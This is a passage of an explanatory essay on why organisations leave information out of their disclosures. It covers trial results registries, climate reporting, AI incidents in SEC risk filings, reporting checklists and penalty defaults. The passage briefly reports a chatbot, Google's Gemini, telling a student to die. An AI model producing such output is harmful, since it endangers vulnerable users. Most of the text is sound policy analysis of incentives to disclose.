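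By November 2026, the EMA was publishing its own figure for the share of due trials without results. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, reports that this share was below 10%, down from 42% in the May study.

| Count | Share with results | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 | 63.8% | Results submitted at any time |
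| United States, 2026 | 70.4% | Any results information submitted |
| EU's older register, 2018 | 49.5% | Results on the register |
| CTIS, study of May 2026 | 58.1% | Number of participants and data for all primary outcomes |
| CTIS, EMA figure, autumn 2026 | Over 90% | Results on the register, apparently with no check for completeness |

Much of the fall from 42% missing to under 10% may come from counting differently. If each of the 47 deficient documents belonged to a different trial among the 98, counting uploads would have left only 51 trials missing, or 22%. Regulators, unlike outsiders, also know which sponsors have permission to report late. The rest of the fall could well be real, because sponsors had received reminders over the summer and some had simply been late. But the EMA's figure doesn't show whether the newer documents contain any results.

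### Companies and universities

Companies report results more often than universities. In the 2018 European study, commercial sponsors had posted 68% of their due results, compared with 11% for other sponsors. The gap is still wide in France, where 69% of private-sector trials and 21% of public-sector trials completed in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). DeVito and colleagues found the same pattern in the United States, where sponsors with many trials also did much better than those with few.

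The difference between companies and universities makes more sense if the main obstacle to reporting results is labour and know-how. A large company has staff who submit results all year round. A hospital doctor who runs one trial has to learn the system for a single use, after the grant has run out, and may already have published an article and consider the job done. Companies also have to deal with the regulator again when they want their next product approved. Competition can't explain the difference, because companies have more secrets to protect than universities do. Legal exposure isn't a good explanation either, since a drug company faces more lawsuits than a professor.

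Marty Makary, then the head of the FDA, gave a different explanation when the agency announced its reminders, saying that companies far too often suppress unfavourable results. Some surely do, and the FDA is right that hidden failures make drugs look better than they are. But a count of missing results can't show that the missing ones are worse than the rest, and universities, which have no share price to protect, leave more results unreported. Testing Makary's claim would require obtaining the overdue results and comparing them with those reported on time.

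Companies also report results late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year on average to appear.

### Notices without fines

A sponsor that breaks the American law first gets a private letter, called a Pre-Notice, asking it to correct the problem. If it doesn't, the FDA can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, and the sponsor then has 30 days to act. After that the FDA can fine it up to $10,000 a day, on top of up to $10,000 for the violation itself, as CenterWatch's *FDA Finalizes Enforcement Procedure for ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* explains. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe more than $3 million:

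335 days × $10,000 = $3.35 million

The FDA issued its first notice of noncompliance in April 2021. Its public list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, showed eight notices and no fines in July 2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, sent in October to Duchesnay and Addex. That makes at least ten notices in five and a half years, or about one for every 300 trials that the FDA wrote about in March.

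Notices do seem to work on the sponsors that get them. UAEM, a campaign group for access to medicines, calls them highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. The FDA's list shows a response letter for each of the six notices from 2021 to 2024, dated between three and a half and ten months after the notice. This suggests that the sponsors took far longer than 30 days, perhaps with the FDA's permission, although they may have made the corrections before the letters were written.

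This procedure also gives other sponsors a reason to wait. The fine of $10,000 a day starts only 30 days after a notice, so a sponsor can ignore the deadline, report the results if a notice arrives, and expect to pay nothing. Even if the FDA fined every notified sponsor the full $3.35 million, a one-in-300 chance of a notice would make the expected fine about $11,000 per trial. That is a trivial sum for a large company, and it may be less than a small team would spend on preparing the results.

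The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, can also withhold grants from researchers who haven't reported earlier trials. This threat could matter more to a university than an unlikely fine. In Europe, national regulators can impose sanctions for missing CTIS results, but Citeline knew of none so far. Until recently, some regulators may not have known which trials were overdue. According to Bruckner, one said a few months before November 2026 that it couldn't identify them, a problem the EMA has since fixed.

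### Does naming late sponsors help?

Outsiders have used the registries to publish lists of overdue trials that regulators didn't publish. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* covers trials whose results have come due under American law since January 2018. It lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late, ranks sponsors, and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. Researchers at Oxford still update it and run a similar tracker for the older European register. A Polish team is now building one for the newer European register, CTIS.

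The American evidence on publicly naming the sponsors of late trials is discouraging. DeVito and colleagues found no improvement since July 2018, even though the tracker had been running for more than a year when they did their count. A university may never learn that it appears in a table of thousands of late trials, and its patients and donors are unlikely to check it.

Europe improved much more. The EMA put the share of completed trials with results at 68.2% in April 2019, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. Seven months earlier, the Oxford team had published its 49.5% figure and launched the European tracker. But the two figures may not cover the same trials, and sponsors were also under pressure from others, including a British parliamentary committee that had pressed universities and hospitals to report their trials.

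The tracker named late sponsors in every country, so differences between countries help to separate these influences. By May 2021, the most active non-commercial sponsors in Britain, such as universities and hospitals, had posted results on the European register for 94% of their due trials. The figure was 69% in Belgium, 58% in Germany, and lower still in Spain, France and the Netherlands. Naming alone can't explain why Britain did so much better. Pressure from Parliament, which could embarrass a vice-chancellor in person, is a more likely reason, though the committee could draw on the tracker's names and numbers.

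Some national regulators later began to contact late sponsors directly. According to RAPS, TranspariMED called these efforts "remarkably successful", but four other agencies were doing little or nothing. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* mentions a recommendation that regulators in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden start contacting sponsors. The reported success suggests that a direct message from someone with authority works better than being listed in a public table. The evidence is weak because the regulators that sent messages may also have had more cooperative sponsors, and TranspariMED campaigns for such messages.

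Publicity may work better on regulators than on sponsors. After the CTIS study came out in May 2026, Health Action International (2026) and other groups wrote to the EMA's board on 15 June to complain about weak compliance. The EMA replied on 2 July in its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). It listed new email reminders and a way for each country to track its overdue trials, and promised to publish figures by the end of the year, which it had started doing by November. Some of this work must have been under way before the letter, but the timing suggests that a public count of missing results made it more urgent.

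American notices can't settle the question because they combine public naming with a threat. The FDA posts each notice on its website, and the NIH adds it to the trial's record. Pre-Notices carry a similar threat without the publicity, so comparing how sponsors respond to the two would help, although sponsors that receive a notice have already ignored a Pre-Notice. UAEM petitioned the FDA to publish its Pre-Notices too, but the FDA's public list still contains only the later notices.

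### Data available on request

Many medical papers include a statement that the authors will share their data on reasonable request. The statement takes seconds to write, and many authors must say something about data before a journal will publish their paper. It is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can email the authors and ask for the data.

In 2022, Gabelica and colleagues requested the data behind 1,792 biology and medicine papers whose authors had offered to share it. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* reports that 123 authors, or 6.9%, supplied usable data, and the other 1,669 declined or didn't answer. Some had probably changed jobs or lost the files, and a few may have found the request unreasonable. Sharing patient data can also raise privacy problems, although the authors could have considered those before making the offer.

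*Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, a smaller study, compared 65 trials published before journal editors adopted a policy on data-sharing statements with 65 published after it. None of the earlier papers had a statement, and 11 of the later ones did. Six of those 11 said that the data were not available. The other five offered the data on request, but when the researchers followed the instructions, they got no replies.

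They obtained data for two trials from before the policy and two from after it. All four came from authors who hadn't promised anything.

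## Climate reports and company risk filings

Annual reports to investors also contain many statements that take little effort to make, as offers to share data do. Some are part of ESG reporting, which covers environmental, social and governance matters such as pollution, the treatment of workers and how the board runs the company. The best-known template for climate disclosure came from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), created by an international body of financial authorities. In 2017 the task force recommended eleven disclosures under four headings.

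| Heading | What a company should describe |
|---|---|
| Governance | How the board and managers oversee climate risk |
| Strategy | What climate change could do to the business, including under different warming scenarios |
| Risk management | How the company finds and handles climate risks |
| Metrics and targets | Emissions, other figures and goals |

The governance and risk management headings mostly cover process. To estimate a company's losses, an investor needs the information under the other two headings, and outsiders can also check more of it. An outsider can compare emissions with fuel use or with the previous year's figure, but hardly anyone outside the boardroom can tell how seriously directors discuss the climate.

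### What changed after 2017

Thousands of companies and associations endorsed the TCFD. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Webersinke tested whether endorsers then disclosed more. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences to find climate information and sort it under the TCFD's four headings. They ran it on six years of annual reports from more than 800 endorsers, including reports from before 2017 as a baseline.

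By 2020 the share of the reports devoted to this information had risen by only about 1.9 percentage points, mostly in governance and risk management. Information on strategy and metrics remained especially scarce outside energy and utilities. Bingler and colleagues conclude that endorsement was cheap talk, meaning a statement that is easy to make and commits the speaker to little, and that companies may have just rearranged what they already published.

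The method probably exaggerates the contrast between headings, because it measures the amount of text. A company can report its emissions in one line of a table but needs several paragraphs to describe a committee. Many companies also put their emissions in a separate sustainability report, which the study didn't cover. Because every company in the sample had endorsed the TCFD, the comparison can't show what they would have written if they hadn't.

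Hejrani, at the University of Auckland, compared American endorsers with non-endorsers over twelve years. After 2017 the endorsers disclosed significantly more about governance, risk management and strategy, but not about metrics. Endorsement may therefore have had more effect on disclosure than Bingler and colleagues thought, but neither study found much sign that it led companies to publish more figures.

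### Do companies report governance first because they have it first?

Companies may have an innocent reason for writing so much about governance. A board can set up a climate committee in an afternoon, while a company may need years to measure its emissions properly. If that explains the pattern, governance disclosures should be common early on, and emissions figures should become common later.

The TCFD's own counts fit this pattern poorly. They record whether a company discloses each of the eleven items, however briefly. FM magazine's *Engagement, consistency key to bridging climate reporting gaps* describes an early count in which strategy was the most disclosed heading and governance the least. Disclosure of board oversight rose by 25 percentage points between fiscal 2020 and 2022, about as much as disclosure of climate risks and opportunities (26) and targets (24), according to the Financial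 Stability Board's *2023 TCFD status report* (2023). The Society for Corporate Governance's *Climate disclosure TCFD update* (2023) reports that by 2022 the most commonly disclosed item worldwide was climate metrics, at 71%. Board oversight came first only in North America, at 65%.

These counts also weigh against the claim that companies fill the easiest fields first. A company can explain how climate risk fits into its overall risk management in one paragraph that no outsider could refute. Yet only 18% of companies did so in fiscal 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Climate-related Disclosures by U.S.-based and Other Companies*, while emissions reporting rose by ten points in a year. Perhaps most companies haven't combined the two processes and would rather leave the item out than invent something.

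In 2022, companies were least likely to report how well their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios. Lack of information is a good explanation here, since someone has to model the business under each scenario before the company has anything to report.

France offers some evidence that companies can produce the harder information when they have to. It has required detailed climate reporting from large financial institutions since 2016, and by 2020 Bingler and colleagues found that French reports contained much more about strategy and metrics than reports from elsewhere. French companies may differ in other ways, but a general inability to produce the figures can't explain the gap. Companies with higher emissions tend to write more under every heading except governance, so the amount of governance text is a poor guide to how much a company has at stake.

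The headline rates need care too:

| Companies disclosing | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one item | 90% | 82% |
| At least five items | 58% | 44% |
| All eleven items | 4% | 2–3% |

The apparent fall in disclosure may reflect a change in the sample rather than in companies' behaviour, as can happen in Stanford's transparency index. The first column covers 1,365 companies that had reported in three successive years, while the second covers 3,814. The second column comes from the IFRS Foundation's *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024), which describes disclosure as still growing.

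### Vague commitments and emissions

The same team then looked at how specific companies' climate promises were. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, used 14,584 annual reports from large listed companies between 2010 and 2020. Their cheap talk index is a simple fraction:

cheap talk index = climate commitments without specifics ÷ all climate commitments

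Bingler and colleagues measure cheap talk as the share of a company's commitments that lack numbers, so a company that makes ten commitments and gives numbers for four of them scores 0.6. Over the decade, commitments grew by nearly 20%, while cheap talk grew by almost 80%.

Companies that endorsed the TCFD scored about 0.035 higher on the index than others in the same country, sector and year, though the difference was weaker after 2017. Companies that investors pressured through the Climate Action 100+ campaign scored 0.036 to 0.063 lower. Investors may get more detail by questioning management, and asking again after a vague answer, than by relying on a template. But the campaign chose its targets, mostly big emitters, and they may already have had more detailed plans.

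The evidence on emissions is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. Bingler and colleagues found no clear relationship between cheap talk and emissions growth over the whole period, although companies with vaguer commitments increased their total emissions more between 2017 and 2020. The equation in their slides pairs each year's language with the same year's change in emissions, so it doesn't show that the vague promises came first. The whole model explains only about 7% of the variation in total emissions growth.

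Companies with more negative environmental news made vaguer commitments, and vaguer commitments were followed by more negative news the next year. A company facing criticism may well want to promise something quickly, before it has worked out what it can deliver.

*Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) analyzes managers' prepared remarks separately from their answers to questions and finds that the two relate differently to later changes in emissions. So an investor shouldn't treat a score for vague language as a forecast of what a company will emit.

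### Where climate reporting is compulsory

The TCFD disbanded in October 2023, after the International Sustainability Standards Board had built the TCFD's recommendations into a new standard, IFRS S2. Companies must follow the standard only where a government adopts it. The IFRS Foundation reported that by September 2024, 30 jurisdictions with about 57% of the world's GDP had decided to use the board's standards or were taking steps to do so. Britain has required quoted and large private companies to produce reports based on the TCFD's recommendations since April 2022. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate rule in March 2024, suspended it a month later because of a court challenge, and stopped defending it in 2025.

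Even the new standard lets a company leave out some of the hardest figures in its first year of reporting. The Financial Stability Board's *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023) says a company may omit its Scope 3 emissions, which come from its suppliers and customers. For an oil company, these include emissions from the fuel its customers burn, so they are usually most of the total.

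The EU has its own, broader reporting standards, but in December 2025 its lawmakers agreed to require them only for companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. This exempts most of the companies originally due to report. The lawmakers also dropped a planned move to stricter outside assurance, so an auditor still has to report only that it found no sign of serious error.

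There is little good evidence on whether making reports compulsory makes them more specific, though the French results are encouraging. Australia began to require climate reports from its largest companies in 2025. *Early impressions from financial year reporters*, from a commercial provider that scores reports with its own software, gives scores of 83% for governance, 70% for risk management, 67% for strategy and 61% for metrics. This is the order Bingler and colleagues described, though a score of 61% suggests the metrics sections are far from empty. After their first study, they recommended compulsory reporting as a possible cure for cheap talk, but after their second they warned that even compulsory TCFD reports would be too imprecise without further standards and guidance.

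The closest test of outside checks in this research covers companies that announced a climate target through the Science Based Targets initiative, which has a third party verify targets. These companies' other commitments were no more specific than those of similar companies. A verifier who approves one target has no reason to correct the rest of the annual report. A full audit of climate disclosures might do more, because the auditor would have to read the vague sentences too.

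### 307 AI incidents and four specific reports

American public companies must include a section on risk factors in the annual reports they file with the SEC. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the warnings were generic.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) asked whether these filings also report what has already gone wrong. They started with 1,389 incidents between 2019 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. They then linked the organisation that built or used each system to a US-listed company, tracing subsidiaries to their parents and checking who owned them at the time.

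The researchers excluded most incidents. In 398 cases the database named no identifiable organisation, in 400 the researchers couldn't match the organisation confidently, 243 involved private companies, and 41 involved foreign or delisted companies. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, 238 of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. The researchers searched each company's filings for the next twelve months, looking for the event itself, the technology and the type of harm.

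| Most specific relevant text in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or investigation that followed from it | 3 | 1.0% |
| General warning about both the technology and the harm | 84 | 27.4% |
| General warning about one of the two | 194 | 63.2% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The second row is the least reliable. A second coder disagreed about all three of its cases, and a later review moved one to the first row. If the other two don't belong in the second row either, only five incidents appeared in the filings in any specific form, so seven is an upper limit. The researchers read every relevant filing for forty of the remaining incidents and found nothing they had missed.

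Companies mostly reported an incident when money or a court was already involved. Zillow disclosed about $304 million in charges when it closed its business of buying and selling homes with an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge connected with Cruise, its self-driving car company. Companies did not specifically report any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, or any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

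The structure of the filing helps explain this. Accounting rules require companies to report the amount of a large loss, whatever caused it. In the legal proceedings section, they must give the court, the parties and the alleged facts of each important case. The risk section requires no comparable details. A company must explain what could go wrong, but it can do so without stating whether it has already happened.

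### What a reasonable investor would want to know

A company that omits an incident from its filings isn't necessarily breaking the law, because American securities law focuses on material facts. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh how likely it is against how large it would be.

Suppose that a chatbot's bad advice has a one in ten chance of costing its maker $50 million:

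10% × $50 million = $5 million

An expected loss of $5 million matters a lot to a company that earns $20 million a year and hardly at all to one that earns $100 billion. Courts don't just compare the loss with earnings, since a small sum can still reveal something important about a business. But the example shows why a giant company can have dozens of incidents and report none.

Chincholikar and Chawla give several other reasons why an incident might not have been reportable. It may have had no financial or legal consequences, or the company may have disclosed it somewhere else, such as on its own website. In 14 cases the company had only hosted somebody else's content or use of AI, and in eight the database merely mentioned the company. No American rule specifically required companies to report AI incidents. Readers can't tell which reason applies, because companies don't have to give one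 in a risk filing. Some sustainability standards do require a company to explain each omission.

Companies don't always have to report even material facts. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, but not over pure silence. A company with an embarrassing test result may therefore be safer saying nothing about it than disclosing only part of it.

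Materiality also leaves out harm that costs the company nothing. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies disclosed before and after each one. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company had mentioned that type of risk at all. By this lenient test, companies disclosed 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

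Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 show the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings covered that type of risk both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings didn't mention that type of risk before or after. A harmful chatbot can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, while readers who lose a newspaper have nobody obvious to sue.

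Companies may mention more types of risk when they have more incidents, and so match some incidents by luck. The researchers tested this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 29% of the harms to society, but they actually warned of 1%. The researchers didn't observe what the incidents cost, so they can't rule out that companies failed to disclose some expensive harms.

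Allmendinger and colleagues found no matching disclosure for half of their 1,901 incidents, while Chincholikar and Chawla found nothing related for only 7% of theirs. The second study's standard was looser because it accepted a warning about either the technology or the harm. The two studies agree closely on specific reports. In Allmendinger and colleagues' sample, companies reported 33 incidents themselves, or 1.7%.

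### Why a general warning is safer

Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to write more in risk filings, provided the text stays general, whereas in most of the earlier cases it was a reason to write less.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a safe harbour, or protection from private lawsuits, for statements about the future. When a company's sales forecast proves wrong, investors generally can't win damages over it if the company labelled it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements". These have to name important factors that could make the result different, but they don't have to include the one that eventually does.

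So each extra warning gives some protection and has almost no downside. Consider a company that forecasts strong sales of an AI assistant. To help protect the forecast, it could warn that the assistant "may produce harmful or inaccurate output, which could lead to lawsuits". It could also report that the assistant gave dangerous medical advice in 40 of 10,000 tests last year. Investors would find this far more useful, but the safe harbour doesn't cover it because it describes the past. Investors could sue over the figure if it were wrong, and injured patients could quote it even if it were right.

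The law uses the word "meaningful" to exclude boilerplate warnings, and courts have refused protection to warnings that would fit any company. The SEC discourages generic risk factors and wants companies to put any they include at the end of the section under a separate heading. But a warning can name the company's product without disclosing how often it fails, so these rules are better at removing generic warnings than at getting companies to disclose figures.

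A general warning can also become misleading once the event it describes has happened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented misuse of its users' data as a possibility when it knew the misuse had already happened. Companies therefore have a reason to update a warning after an incident, but few do so in any detail. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 845 incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both before and afterwards. They found that 45% led to no change in the relevant passage and 44% led only to changes that added nothing about the risk. Only 23 incidents led to a revision that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved. Many of the incidents were too small to matter to investors, so the other filings were not necessarily unlawful.

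Companies that warned of cyberattacks used to be more likely to suffer one later, so the warnings were useful to investors. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, because companies began to include the warning whether or not they were especially exposed. AI warnings may also be becoming less useful as they multiply. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but specific reports remained rare.

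The SEC later added a more demanding rule for cyberattacks. Since 2023, companies have had to report a material attack within four days of deciding it is material. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, use that rule as a model for reporting AI incidents. Such a rule would produce more reports like Zillow's, with a date and a description of the event. It wouldn't help the Turkish news outlets, because their losses still wouldn't be material to Alphabet's investors.

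Congress has gone further for mines, requiring operators since 2010 to report safety violations and deaths at their mines in SEC filings, whether or not an investor would consider them material. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries fell after the requirement took effect.

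## Ways to make an omission visible and costly

Regulators and editors often respond to missing information by introducing a form. For animal experiments, many journals endorsed the ARRIVE guidelines, a list of what a paper should report. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* compared 2015 papers on pain relief, anaesthesia and animal welfare, and found that those in endorsing journals were no more complete than those in other journals. Only 13% of papers in endorsing journals, and 20% in the others, reported how the researchers assigned animals to groups.

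Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (IICARus), tested a stronger measure than endorsement. The journal *PLOS ONE* randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. One group went through the usual process. For the other, the journal emailed authors that their paper could not advance until they completed an ARRIVE checklist, listing the page where each item appeared. If they ignored two requests, the journal sent the paper on anyway. Trained assessors then read the 672 accepted papers without knowing which group each came from.

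Forms came back for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, but no paper in either group followed the whole guideline. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items with the checklist and 36.8% without it.

| Information in the paper | Usual process | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' living conditions | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether researchers assigned animals at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
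| Whether assessors knew which treatment an animal had | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Animals left out of the analysis | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Sample size calculation | 3.5% | 7.6% |

Of the 38 items, only living conditions showed a statistically significant improvement. The other four rows come from a looser analysis without significance tests. The researchers designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, so the improvement in reporting random assignment may also be real.

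Temperature, lighting and food are easy to look up, and reporting them doesn't embarrass anyone. A sentence about whether the assessors knew the treatment is just as short, but an author who hadn't concealed it from them would have to admit a weakness. Lack of time therefore doesn't explain why the checklist improved reporting of the housing conditions but not of the concealment. Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the papers, so an author could also give a page number for information that wasn't there.

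Nature's journals had more success after May 2013, when they began requiring authors to complete a ten-item checklist while revising a paper. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) counted the papers on live animals that covered all four of random assignment, concealed treatment, sample size and exclusions. The count rose from 0 of 203 papers before the change to 31 of 181 after. In matched papers from other publishers, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the rise.

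That study wasn't randomised, and it can't show which difference from IICARus mattered. Nature's checklist was shorter, and it reached authors when they were close to publishing in a prestigious journal and had a lot to lose by ignoring it. Authors could also satisfy the assessors by stating that nobody had concealed the treatment. Still, about five in six papers left out at least one of the four items. Hair and colleagues cite earlier evidence that papers improve when reviewers check them against a guideline, a step their own trial left out.

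### Blanks that need a reason

A typed omission makes an organisation explain why it hasn't answered a question, whereas a checklist shows only that the question exists. For example, the Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards companies use for sustainability reports, permits four reasons for leaving out required information and requires a specific explanation for each (GRI, 2021).

| Reason | What the organisation must add |
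|---|---|
| Not applicable | Why the question doesn't apply |
| Legal prohibitions | The specific prohibition |
| Confidentiality constraints | The specific constraints |
| Information unavailable or incomplete | What is missing and why, the steps to obtain it, and when the organisation expects to have it |

Companies give their reasons in an index that lists each disclosure and where to find it. One company said it was too busy to report to Stanford's transparency index, but that isn't one of the reasons GRI accepts. A busy company would have to choose the last reason on GRI's list and give a date. GRI doesn't allow companies to omit seven of the disclosures for any reason. These include corrections to earlier figures, outside assurance, and how the company decided which topics to cover.

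If a company has no policy on human rights, GRI lets it comply by saying so. A similar rule for AI would accept "we did not run this test" as a complete answer, but a developer that ran the test and withheld the result would have to explain what prevents publication. This would help the honest firms in Dye's model, which have no results and no way to prove that they have none. A developer hiding a bad result would have to lie or admit that the result exists, and an investigator with access to its files could expose the lie.

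Vodafone Egypt's *ESG Appendix*, for example, marks the disclosure on collective bargaining agreements "Information unavailable" and explains that the company is introducing a digital tool and will include the data in its new sustainability report. It gives no date, although GRI requires an expected time frame. But readers now know where to look for the figure, and they can argue that a payroll department could have estimated it without a new tool.

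Companies can avoid the GRI rule in several ways. They decide which topics are important and which disclosures are relevant, and GRI sets no minimum number of topic disclosures. A company that judges water pollution unimportant may therefore never have to explain why it reports no figure for it. If GRI has a standard for the company's industry, however, the company must list the topics it rejected and say why. A company can also report "with reference to" the standards rather than "in accordance with" them, in which case its index lists only what it reports and doesn't show omissions.

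GRI also warns that frequent appeals to confidentiality damage a report's credibility, but it doesn't limit how many a company can make. Anthropic used the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 items in Stanford's index. A stricter template could require a company to explain, for each item it withholds, what a rival or an attacker would do with the answer.

There is little evidence on whether GRI's reasons for omission lead companies to publish more. Consulting Magazine (2026) describes a GRI study of 1,000 listed companies in which 91% published a sustainability report but fewer than a third gave figures for air pollution. Part of that gap may be because some of the companies don't follow GRI's standards and others hardly pollute the air.

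### Fields that reject incomplete answers

An online form can require a unit, a date or a sample size before it saves an answer. ClinicalTrials.gov partly does this, since sponsors enter results in tables with a unit and the number of participants. A form for AI tests could require the same details for a failure rate, along with the exact version of the model.

Sample size matters most when a test finds nothing wrong. If a model fails in none of its attempts, the highest failure rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

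3 ÷ number of attempts

A company could report "no failures observed" after 30 attempts or after 3,000. The true failure rate could be as high as 10% in the first case, but is unlikely to exceed 0.1% in the second.

If the company chooses the unit, it can make the same behaviour look much safer. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of its messages. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a twenty-message conversation is:

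1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A form should therefore require a specific unit, not just any unit. Even then, software checks only whether an answer is in the right format. Trainer, the program that fills in model cards on Hugging Face, reported a precise error figure for "the None dataset". Any test for a missing number would accept that entry, though it doesn't identify a dataset.

In prose fields, people or perhaps language models have to score boilerplate as blank. They can identify it by asking whether a different organisation could have given the same answer. Johnston's experiment with an imaginary company suggests that much of Anthropic's training data statement would fail this test. But a company can pass by adding irrelevant details. For example, an answer that names the safety committee's chair and lists its four meeting dates fits no other company but leaves out what the committee found. Scorers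 therefore also have to check whether the answer settles the question.

Scorers won't always agree. The assessors in IICARus had to match model answers on three practice papers in a row before they could start, yet their agreement varied widely between questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.90 on whether the title named the species and −0.03, slightly worse than chance, on whether the paper stated its unit of analysis. A company could reasonably contest a fine that depended on a question like the second. In the earlier example with four fields, scorers had to catch more than five in seven vague answers before a company did better by publishing test results. That rate seems achievable only for narrow questions with sample answers.

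### Penalty defaults and a tonne of steel

Scorers have less to argue about if every missing answer has a fixed consequence. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner developed this idea for contracts in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). When a contract doesn't cover something, a court applies a default rule. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a "penalty default", a rule that one party dislikes, so that this party reveals what it knows to avoid the rule. Lawyers had generally thought the default should be what most parties would have wanted.

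Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft to the engineers making a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the miller his lost profits because the carrier hadn't known what a delay would cost. After that, customers who stood to lose an unusual amount from a delay had a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier could then take more care or charge more.

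The European Union applies a penalty default to imported steel. Since January 2026, its carbon border levy has charged importers for the carbon dioxide released in making steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods. An importer can use the producer's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them. Otherwise it must use a default value, normally based on the average for the exporting country plus a mark-up. Under rules the Commission adopted in December 2025, the mark-up for steel is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. If there is no reliable data for a country, the default is based on the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne.

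Suppose that the average in some country is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and that the carbon price is €75. One plant there emits 1.8 tonnes and another 2.5. The EU also subtracts an allowance for the free permits its own steelmakers still receive, but leaving that aside, the gain from verified data is:

(default value − actual emissions) × €75

| Year | Default with mark-up | Gain per tonne of steel, cleaner plant | Gain per tonne of steel, dirtier plant |
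|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.2 tonnes | €30 | −€22.50 |
| 2027 | 2.4 tonnes | €45 | −€7.50 |
| 2028 | 2.6 tonnes | €60 | €7.50 |

The cleaner plant has a reason to verify its emissions immediately, while the dirtier one saves money by not disclosing until 2028, when the default first exceeds its real emissions. A plant that emits 3 tonnes would never have a reason to disclose. A penalty default therefore distinguishes only among producers that emit less than the default, and setting it too low protects the worst emitters.

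A producer with several plants can also report accurate data and still avoid cutting its emissions, by sending steel from its cleanest plant to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Importers don't have to file their first annual declarations until September 2027, so it is too early to know how many will choose the default.

Regulators can estimate a country's steel emissions from its fuel use and production methods. They have no comparable data for estimating how often an AI model helps with sabotage, so a numerical default would be close to a guess. A default action is easier to set. Anthropic adopted one voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. A law could similarly require strong biological safeguards until a developer shows that they are unnecessary. This wouldn't penalize a developer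 that already uses such safeguards for leaving the field blank.

### Grades in restaurant windows

Organisations don't have to fill in the form themselves if inspectors supply the information. In January 1998, after a television report used hidden cameras in restaurant kitchens, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but diners seldom saw the results.

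Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the cards in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The study became a standard example of disclosure improving a product as well as informing its buyers.

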